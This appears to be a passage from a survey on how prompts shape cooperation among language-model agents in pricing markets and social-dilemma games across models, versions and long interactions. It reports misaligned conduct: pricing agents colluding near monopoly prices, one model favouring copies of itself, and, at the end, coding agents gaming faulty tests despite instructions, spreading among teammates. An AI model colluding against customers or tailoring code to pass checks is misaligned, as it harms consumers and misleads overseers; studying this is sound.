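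Fish and colleagues ran each version of the prompt 21 times and looked at the last 50 periods. Prices and profits were above the competitive level with both prompts, but clearly higher with the one that included the phrase about profitability. With that prompt, total profits were close to the monopoly level and prices were sometimes above the monopoly price. The prompts differed in several phrases, so it isn't clear which phrase mattered most. The remark about lower prices probably did not work by teaching the agents something new, because agents with the other prompt gave the same answer when asked about it.

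These agents behaved like conditional cooperators, although no one had asked them to cooperate. On average, they cut their prices after a rival did and raised them after a rival did, and the response faded over several periods. The pattern was stronger with the profitability prompt. Such responses make undercutting less attractive, which is how human firms can sustain high prices without an agreement.

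One possible reason, based on the agents' written plans, is that they were trying to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset earlier games and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which led to substantially higher prices. But the 239 sentences came from a set of more than 88,000, so avoiding price wars may explain only part of the difference between the prompts.

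The original experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well use different models. Lee put four agents in a similar market, using the cheapest current models from four developers with as little reasoning as possible. The prompt was a shortened form of the one about profitability. Lee measured collusion by how far average profit $\bar{\pi}$ had moved from the competitive level $\pi^N$ towards the monopoly level $\pi^M$:

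$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

When all four firms used the same model, this figure was 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT-5 nano agents earned no more than the competitive profit, but customers did not benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and many customers stopped buying.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT agents were enough to keep prices from settling in any market.

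Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude when they shared a market. DeepSeek and Claude charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. Its rivals could exploit it because it cooperated almost unconditionally. The firm that keeps prices high may therefore not earn the most, which makes it harder for a regulator to decide whom to blame.

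Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) with pairs of agents from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but enforcement from outside the agents did.

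## The same prompt in different model families and versions

In Lee's pricing markets, every agent had the same prompt, but some models colluded far more than others. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another, or on the next version of the same model.

A prompt that works on one model can fail on another because the second model cooperates less to begin with, because the prompt has a smaller effect on it, or because the prompt makes it cooperate less. Suppose a sentence raises one model's cooperation rate from 60% to 95%. A second model might also gain 35 points but go from 10% to 45%, which is still too low to rely on. A third might go from 60% to 65%, and a fourth from 60% to 40%. The second model needs a stronger instruction and the third needs a different one, while for the fourth the sentence has to be removed. The final rate alone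 doesn't show which of these happened.

### Starting rates in high-stakes scenarios

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) compared 15 models on 1,535 scenarios. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios by turning risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, into stories with the structure of one of six two-player games. In one story, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defense minister and a rival state must each choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. The other games are Chicken, Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which the players only need to pick the same option, and a control game in which one option is best for everyone.

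Each model read the story separately from each player's side and recommended an action for that player. A pair of actions counted as a success if it gave the highest total score. On average, the models failed in 39% of scenarios.

That figure includes failures that may not be selfish. Based on the published averages, about two-fifths of the failures come from Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes and the coordination game, where players can fail because they are cautious or guess differently from each other. In Battle of the Sexes, the models succeeded 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both players chose by tossing a coin.

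The table shows success rates by model. In the two middle columns, the value before the arrow is for the full story, and the value after it is for a version with only the payoffs and the labels "Action A" and "Action B".

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | All six games, story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% → 0% | 70% → 90% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% → 0% | 72% → 92% | 79% |
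| GPT-4o | 79% → 29% | 72% → 43% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% → 0% | 55% → 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% → 0% | 31% → 40% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% → 0% | 39% → 27% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% → 0% | 64% → 52% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% → not tested | 31% → not tested | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% → 0% | 85% → 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% → 0% | 20% → 37% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% → 8% | 84% → 22% | 81% |
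| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% → 0% | 79% → 1% | 72% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% → 0% | 38% → 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% → 0% | 85% → 38% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% → 0% | 26% → 32% | 46% |

These scores are lower than ordinary cooperation rates because both choices have to be right. GPT-5.1 cooperated on both sides in 44% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories and defected on both in 27%. If it cooperated on only one side in the rest, it cooperated in a little under 60% of its individual choices. Unreadable replies also count as failures. Excluding them raises Qwen3 30B's overall score from 33% to 43%, so some of its apparent lack of cooperation is a formatting problem.

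Success does not rise or fall steadily across versions within a family. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it fell from 79% with GPT-4o to 44% with GPT-5.1. Moving from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 with the same prompts raised it to 59%, but lowered success in Stag Hunt from 55% to 31%. Gemini 3 Flash did far better in Stag Hunt than Gemini 3 Pro, a model of the same generation. Chance explains little of these differences. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios, a model's overall score typically varied by 1.6 points.

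Claude Opus 4.5's 98% comes from games between two copies of the model. When it was paired with the other models, its success rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 44 points lower on average, because mutual cooperation requires both players to cooperate.

There is little evidence on models released since September 2026. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models in simulated worlds where agents share an orchard or have to clean up so that apples can grow. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard productive for much longer than the GPT models, which stripped it early in every trial. Claude seems to have worked out that waiting would let the apples regrow, so the difference may reflect planning as much as willingness to cooperate. None of the models fully solved either problem. There seem to be no published cooperation tests of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 yet.

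### The same edit with different effects

Removing the story from the prompt nearly eliminated mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5, the most cooperative of the 15 models with the story, never achieved mutual cooperation without it. GPT-4o became the most cooperative of those tested, with a mutual cooperation rate of 29%. A ranking of models by cooperation may therefore hold only for one style of prompt.

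In Stag Hunt, the same edit raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 70% to 90% but cut Llama 3.3 70B's from 84% to 22%. Not all such changes are strategic. Without the stories, Llama 3.2 3B almost never succeeded in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or the control game but succeeded every time in the coordination game, a pattern it would produce if it always picked the same label.

Cobben and colleagues also kept the story and added the payoffs as numbers. Averaged over the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, success fell by 10.6 points. Success rates fell by 15 to 30 points for Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 models, which together account for most of the drop. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, while Grok 4.1 Fast's rose. Grok started at 2% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its rate there could hardly have fallen.

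Numbers alone did not affect Claude Sonnet 4.5, but removing the story cut its cooperation rate from 75% to zero. Its cooperation apparently depended on the stakes described in the story. An operator whose harness reduces a negotiation to a table of scores might remove what was making the agent cooperate.

Models also differed in how much the order of the options affected them. In the coordination game, two players who see the options in the same order can succeed by both choosing the first one. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order, the success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by 3 for GPT-5.1 and 21 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-4o's success rate dropped to 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

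Direct instructions about goals have more predictable effects. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, added single sentences to a neutral description of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost always, and "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate regardless of the previous outcome. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated somewhat less after the other player had exploited it.

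The models responded differently to milder sentences. "Maximize your own number of points" pushed them all toward defection, but only some abandoned cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected. Llama 3.3 70B opened by cooperating and kept cooperating as long as both players did, and GPT-5 remained willing to cooperate in some situations.

With no added sentence, four of the five models cooperated in every first round, and Gemini did so in 41 of 50 trials. The models differed much more after exploiting the other player, which a test of only the first round would not have shown. Claude went back to cooperating in all 50 trials, Llama in 49, GPT-5 in 27, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none.

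Pal and colleagues also found that none of the models adapted sensibly to every change in the game. Claude kept the same strategy whether the chance of the game ending after each round was 1% or 50%, although cooperation is much harder to justify when the game is likely to end soon. GPT-5 and Gemini became less cooperative as that chance grew. When the prompt gave the exact number of rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one, when the other player could no longer retaliate. A prompt that mentions a deadline could therefore change GPT-5's behavior without affecting the other models.

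Information about the other player also affects some models more than others. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used prompts that described the other player as cooperative, competitive or unknown before a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. After setting aside variation due to other factors, they found that this description accounted for 66% of the remaining variation in cooperation for GPT-4o, but 17% for Claude 3.5 and 14% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude and Gemini relied more on what the other player actually did.

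The experiments in earlier sections fit this pattern. Ye and colleagues' bullet list, Kundu and colleagues' similarity statements, and the rewording of Wang and Zhang's vote each had a large effect on some models and little or none on others.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that newer models diverged when the prompt introduced repeated evaluation. Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits gained by copies of itself more than credits gained by others. The other models, including GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3, became more inclined to maximize their immediate credits.

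### Interventions that help more than one model

Cobben and colleagues tried to improve outcomes by adding one of five short texts to the story. One was a message that the other party intended to take the socially best action, and another was a contract that legally committed it to doing so. In a third, a mediator recommended that action to the model. The other two attached a penalty to refusing it or a payment to choosing it. The researchers wrote each text in four styles and tested them all on six models.

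All five interventions raised the average success rate. The gain ranged from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator, the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 31%". All six models also gained on average, from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2. These averages don't establish that any one intervention helped every model, and they hide a serious failure in Chicken. Models often went straight after reading that the other driver would swerve. Because both drivers read this, crashes rose from 6% of scenarios to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

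The mediator's success is less impressive than it looks because the prompt includes the right answer. A model that follows advice will score well without weighing the other party's interests. Whoever writes such a prompt must already know the best action, and a dishonest mediator could presumably use the same trust to steer the agent toward a different one. The contracts existed only as text, whereas a real contract would have stopped at least one of the drivers from going straight.

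Tewolde and colleagues built mechanisms that changed the game itself. A mediator played for any agent that delegated to it, and contracts transferred points between players. The agents proposed the mediator's rules and the contracts, then voted on them. In other conditions, agents played repeatedly with the same partner, or changed partners each round and could see each player's record. Tewolde and colleagues instructed every agent to maximize its own points.

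They tested these mechanisms in four social dilemmas, with every combination of six models. The table gives each model's average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 under contracts because other players pay it.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
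| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Every model earned more under each of these mechanisms than without one, which is a stronger result than any change of wording has produced across models. The size of the benefit still varied. GPT-4o gained relatively little from the mediator because it did not delegate consistently. Claude gained less from contracts than most other models did, and Tewolde and colleagues attribute this to Claude sometimes being too generous to models that then defected.

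More information did not always help. When the reputation system also showed the records of a player's past partners, Gemini without reasoning earned 0.09, less than it earned with no mechanism.

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its choices (about a fifth in the public goods game), and the others exploited it. Its cooperation may not have been goodwill, because in some replies it said that one action was better whatever the other player did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

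Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in most of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories in *GT-HARMBENCH*, so their near-total defection here can't be a fixed trait. The prompts differed in at least two ways. The ones used here had no high-stakes story and included an instruction to maximize the agent's own points.

### Why versions differ

Reasoning may be one reason newer models defect. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents at a time play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, agents received 20 tokens, decided how many to contribute and chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

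Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The models built to reason before answering contributed less, with 5.4 tokens for o1-mini, 9.2 for o1-preview and 9.3 to 12.6 for o3-mini. o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while the four conventional models never gave so few.

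All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the others in much besides reasoning, which weakens the comparison. A fairer test is to change the reasoning setting of a single model. When o3-mini moved from low to medium to high effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. High effort also produced more extreme behavior, with 30% of contributions at five tokens or fewer. The high-effort agents punished each other so much that they earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. But the high setting had only one run, so the trend is tentative.

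Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether wording could explain the results by recasting the game as a community project in which members invest. Llama still contributed about 94% of its tokens. The researchers describe o1-mini's behavior as largely unchanged too, but its share of very low contributions fell from 69% to 46%. The new wording may or may not have caused this drop, because they ran the new prompt only once, and other single runs of o1-mini with altered payoffs gave shares from 51% to 90%.

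The results from Tewolde and colleagues also suggest that reasoning is not the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Flash defected with reasoning switched off, and so did Qwen3 30B, a model with no built-in reasoning. They speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning produced by earlier ones. If so, a model could have learned to choose as a game theorist would, even when it answers immediately.

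Other parts of training also change between versions. De Melo and colleagues list training data, scale, safety tuning and the use of human feedback among the differences between the older and newer models in their study. The newer models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, relied mainly on the other player's strategy and reputation, and less consistently on pictures of the player's facial expressions. After an upgrade, a prompt that appeals to emotion might therefore become less effective, while one that reports a partner's record might keep working. Versions also differ in how closely they follow instructions. Horton's prompts about fairness and total payoff had no effect on the oldest GPT-3 models, but the newer ones followed them.

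A short stretch of training can greatly change how much a model cooperates. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tracks a model trained on rewards shared by a group. In a public goods game that was not part of the training, the model contributed 81% of its points after 100 training steps, 31% after 150 and about half after 200. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout, so testing only that version of the game would have missed these changes.

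### Moving a tuned prompt to another model

Researchers have studied prompt transfer more directly in tasks unrelated to cooperation. They search automatically for the prompt that works best on one model, then give it to other models unchanged. Transfer seems to work best within a family. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), system prompts tuned for original writing on a small Qwen3 model also improved two Qwen3 models more than fifteen times its size. Prompts tuned on Llama and Mistral models increased the variety of the small Qwen3 model's output only about two-thirds as much as prompts tuned on that model did.

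A prompt tuned on one model often helps other models less, or not at all. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 by less, and in a few cases gave worse results than the original prompt. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), using a system prompt tuned on another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. Shortening a prompt can also make it less likely to work on other models. In an example from *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers cut a prompt down until it only just worked on one Qwen model, and it then failed on all five of the other models.

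However, prompts can transfer successfully between unrelated models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a weaker model's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%.

Most of these tasks have correct answers, so a prompt with good advice can help any model able to use it. In a social dilemma, which has no correct answer, the same advice can lead one model to cooperate and another to defect. Cooperation prompts therefore probably transfer between models less reliably than these results suggest, except for blunt instructions such as "be a saint".

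### Retesting when the model changes

A developer can change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

Many developers also offer dated model names, which are supposed to refer to one fixed version. Using them is a sensible precaution, but they may not guarantee that the model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a GPT-4o version dated August 2024 to evaluate other agents. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, but eight identical runs in June showed an effect of exactly zero. The paper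 attributes the change to an unannounced model update. That is possible, but a fault in the software around the model could also produce exactly zero in every run.

An operator can check for such changes by keeping a fixed set of test situations and running them again at every upgrade. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for this, the share of test cases in which two successive versions choose differently:

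$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does in situation $x$, such as cooperating or defecting. $D$ can show a change in behavior even when the cooperation rate stays the same. If the old version cooperates only with partners who cooperated before, and the new one only with partners who defected, both may cooperate 50% of the time, but they act differently in every situation, so $D$ is 1.

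$D$ needs a baseline, because the same model can give different outcomes when run twice. In the repeated runs by Cobben and colleagues, models gave their most common outcome 92% of the time. If there are two possible outcomes, a model that consistent would differ between two runs in about 15% of cases ($2 \times 0.92 \times 0.08$), so a $D$ of 0.15 between versions would not be evidence of change. An operator can measure the baseline by running the old version twice, if it is still available.

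The test should record unreadable replies separately, because some software counts them as defections. In a small manual check of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some added explanations when the prompt had asked only for code. The test should also cover more than the cases that seem most at risk. The title of *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) indicates that no general signal predicts which answers an update will make worse.

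To make a claim about language models in general, researchers need to test several families and several versions of each. Cooperation rates for the OpenAI models in *GT-HARMBENCH* ranged from 44% to 79% in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, so a study of only one of them could have described GPT models as mostly cooperative or mostly uncooperative, depending on which it tested. Gao and Raffo found an even wider range among small open models, from 28% to 100% with one prompt.

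Staying on a fixed version works only while the provider keeps offering it. Cobben and colleagues could not include Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro in their repeated runs because the providers had withdrawn both models. Their scores therefore come from a single run that nobody outside the companies can repeat, although they were two of the three least cooperative models in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. An operator who had tuned a prompt to make either one cooperate would have had to start again on a different model. Models with published weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

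## How long a prompt's effect lasts in repeated interaction

Even if the model never changes, a prompt that works in the first round may not work in the hundredth. By then the record of past rounds is longer, the other player may have defected, the game may be near its end, and someone may have added new instructions.

Cooperation can also fall while agents follow their instructions faithfully. Suppose an operator tells two agents to play tit-for-tat, and each makes the wrong move by accident 1% of the time. The agents then copy each mistake back and forth until another mistake interrupts the pattern. Their cooperation rate in round $t$ is

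$$\frac{1 + 0.98^t}{2}$$

which falls from 99% in the first round to 91% in the tenth and 57% in the hundredth, although neither agent has forgotten its instruction.

An experimenter can check for this by pairing the agent with a program that always cooperates. If cooperation still falls, and the agent doesn't know which round is the last, retaliation can't be the reason. The experimenter can also ask the agent what its instructions are. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) describes a test that counts how often a model breaks a rule it can still restate accurately. It also compares conversations where the user only says "Continue" with ones where the user keeps pressing for changes, which helps separate the effect of length from that of pressure.

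### Instructions in long conversations

Instructions can lose influence even when nobody is exploiting the agent. A 2024 study by Li and colleagues, cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. The usual explanation is that a model divides its attention over all the text in its context, so the system prompt's share shrinks as the conversation grows.

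Leins and colleagues tested four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day in 28-turn conversations. Four models rated how strongly the replies showed symptoms of ADHD, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

Some of that fall may be natural, since a student who has described losing their homework has less reason to bring it up again. But reminders slowed the fall, so the instruction's fading influence probably contributed. Repeating the whole persona prompt reduced the later rate of decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. The most effective method, having another model write a correction about whichever symptoms had faded, reduced it by 87%. This figure may overstate the benefit, because the corrections targeted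 the same symptoms that the raters scored.

None of these reminders stopped the decline. Each reminder stayed in the prompt for only one reply, and its effect also seems to have been brief. When the experimenters repeated the full persona at fixed points, the rating rose by an average of 0.8 points over the stretches with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over those without one. The 5.2-point fall includes the steep drop at the start of the conversation, which somewhat exaggerates the difference.

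Drift may also level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far the word choices of older Llama and Qwen models departed from those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as staying on task. The gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered it. Leins and colleagues saw no leveling off in 28 turns. They suggest that in a task such as booking a flight, the other party's questions keep bringing the goal back into the conversation, whereas the student's friend never mentioned the persona.

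In *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy at following a user's constraints fell by 27% on average from the first turn to the last when the user added or replaced constraints at arbitrary points. When new constraints replaced the old ones, accuracy returned to about its initial level, even late in the conversation. So the number of active instructions seems to matter, as well as the length of the text. An operator who changes an agent's negotiating policy would do better to replace the old policy than to add exceptions to it.

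Repeating the system prompt also uses up space. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) reports a test with room for about 8,000 tokens of conversation. Restating the prompt every turn kept the model following it but took up 40% of that space, which ran out at turn 23. Without the repetition, the space lasted until about turn 36. The software then deleted the oldest text, which was the system prompt, and the model immediately stopped following it. The deletion caused this failure, not a loss of attention to the prompt, and an operator can avoid it by having the harness delete old messages but never the system prompt.

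Current models have room for much more text, but operators usually pay for every token a model reads. Targeted correction costs even more because other models rate the conversation and write the corrections. Frequent reminders can also have side effects. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the repeated rules in Long and Teplica's game as pressure.

### A longer record of past rounds

In a repeated game, the harness usually restates the instructions every round, so they stay recent in the agent's context. Cooperation can still fall. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds each copy could see, from 0 to 80. In every prompt, the researchers gave a 99% chance of another round, told the agent to maximize its total payoff in the long run, and mentioned the long-term objective again after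 the record of past rounds.

The experiments used seven open-weight models and four games. The Prisoner's Dilemma was the standard version. In the public goods game, three players each chose whether to contribute a point, and each contribution gave every player half a point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both received the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gained 2 points and the higher claimant lost 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation. In the Trust Game, one player earned more by defecting whatever the other did, while the other earned most by matching the first player's choice.

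Each cell shows the cooperation rate, in percent, with 0, 2 and 80 past rounds visible.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3, 100, 100 | 8, 74, 53 | 19, 70, 35 | 1, 51, 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47, 92, 21 | 4, 44, 5 | 21, 42, 3 | 3, 29, 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42, 100, 100 | 0, 75, 4 | 2, 93, 13 | 3, 93, 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36, 100, 100 | 3, 100, 100 | 96, 100, 100 | 0, 51, 7 |
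| Llama 4 Scout | 54, 100, 100 | 4, 83, 46 | 35, 99, 100 | 2, 45, 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 82, 97, 85 | 66, 75, 50 | 18, 25, 17 | 15, 38, 35 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 37, 100, 100 | 11, 99, 98 | 26, 89, 8 | 5, 98, 98 |

Agents that see no record of earlier rounds can't reward cooperation or punish defection, and most of them cooperated little. Two visible rounds raised cooperation in every case. As the record grew further, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed above 90% in the other ten. The fall could begin early, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two visible rounds but only 36% with five.

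A drop in the cooperation rate sometimes overstates the loss in score. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 89% to 8%, but its average score only fell from 4.85 to 3.97, so it was probably claiming 4 most of the time. If both players had claimed 2, each would have scored 2. In other cases, the score also fell sharply. GPT-OSS-20B's average score in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 189 to 114 points a round, close to the 100 that players earn when both always defect.

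Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record or its content caused the fall in cooperation. They kept 80 rounds of the Trust Game visible but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the agents had been responding to the recorded defections, and the long prompt alone had not made them lose track of their goal.

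That response is partly reasonable, since an agent whose record is full of defections has good evidence that its partner will defect again. But with a 99% chance of another round, both agents would earn far more by returning to mutual cooperation, which their instructions also favor. A long record makes it harder to return to cooperation, because a defection stays visible for 80 rounds when agents see 80 rounds, and every retaliation adds another. When agents see only two rounds, two rounds of mutual cooperation clear the record. When Liu and colleagues paired a Llama 4 Scout agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80, the agent with the longer record cooperated 28 points less.

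They propose that long records reduce forward-looking reasoning. They compared the number of words about the long term with the number about past events and risk in the agents' written reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, the forward-looking share averaged 0.50 where cooperation lasted and 0.34 where it fell. Words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common as before, while words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer. Word counts can't show whether the reasoning changed before cooperation fell, since an agent that has already given up on cooperation has little reason to write about it.

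Liu and colleagues therefore tested the idea by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose from 50% to 100% in the public goods game. It also rose in the three games not used in training, from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, cooperation still collapsed in some runs with a different number of visible rounds.

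The training taught the model something more general than the moves of one game, but this may have been a habit of cooperating rather than forward-looking reasoning. Liu and colleagues chose the training examples for their reasoning, not their final move, yet 98% of them ended in cooperation. The fine-tuned agents also played copies of themselves, so a model that cooperated with anyone would have done equally well. Training another copy of the model on cooperative examples without forward-looking language would help separate the two explanations.

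Removing the written reasoning had mixed effects. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the Trust Game when it answered immediately, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Gemma, however, contributed 53% of the time in the public goods game with reasoning and never without it. Showing the agent fewer past rounds is a simpler remedy, but the agent then also goes back to cooperating with a partner that repeatedly exploits it.

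### Reminding an agent about the long term

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested a one-sentence reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total score. They added it to the prompts of two small models, Qwen3-8B (which reasons before answering) and Llama 3.1 8B (which does not by default).

They first had each model play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against generous and extortionate programs. The generous programs opened by cooperating and always cooperated after the model did. The extortionate ones opened by defecting, never cooperated after a round in which both had defected, and sometimes defected even after mutual cooperation. Two measures show how the model responded:

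$$\Delta = P(C \mid \text{generous}) - P(C \mid \text{extortionate})$$

$$\rho = P(C \mid \text{both cooperated}) - P(C \mid \text{exploited})$$

$P(C)$ is the model's cooperation rate against one type of program or after one kind of round. "Exploited" means the model cooperated in the previous round while the program defected. A conditional cooperator should score high on both measures. The table shows each score in percentage points, first without the reminder and then with it.

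| | Generous minus extortionate ($\Delta$) | Drop after exploitation ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 53 → 80 | 93 → 91 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −12 → −10 | −28 → −18 |

With the reminder, Qwen kept cooperating with the generous programs over the 30 rounds. Its cooperation with the extortionate programs collapsed quickly with or without the reminder, so it was responding to exploitation, and the prompt had not worn off. Llama cooperated more after a program had exploited it than after mutual cooperation, and the reminder barely changed this. The main results table compares Qwen's score of 80 with the reminder to the average of three reasoning models, 29, instead of to Qwen's own score of 53 without it, which makes the reminder's effect look larger.

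Jung and colleagues also built groups of five agents in which every pair played a ten-round match, and recorded the round in which each agent first defected. In each group, none, two or all five agents had a persona prompt telling them to be "resilient cooperators". In groups with two such agents, the reminder raised Qwen's cooperation and delayed its first defection, but the results for Llama were less consistent. The round of first defection is a rough measure, since it doesn't distinguish a single defection from the start of a collapse in cooperation.

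Agents with the persona prompt cooperated less when only two of the five agents had it than when all five did. The drop ranged from 3.5 points (Qwen) to 23.5 points (Gemma). But the prompt allowed brief retaliation, so agents that defected against unprompted partners may have been following it.

The players knew that each match would last ten rounds, and a reminder about the total score gives an agent no reason to cooperate in the last one. The persona prompt included an explicit instruction not to exploit the final rounds. An operator who wants agents to cooperate until a deadline probably needs to say so in the prompt.

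Longer games are a harder test of whether a prompt's effect lasts. In *The Memory Curse*, cooperation often fell as the visible record grew, even though the prompts stressed the long term in every round. Jung and colleagues' matches lasted at most 30 rounds, so we can't tell from them whether Qwen's improvement would last with a record of 80 rounds.

### When other agents break the rule

Seeing other agents break an instruction can lead an agent to break it too, even when their conduct does that agent no harm. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Every agent was told not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions,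 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

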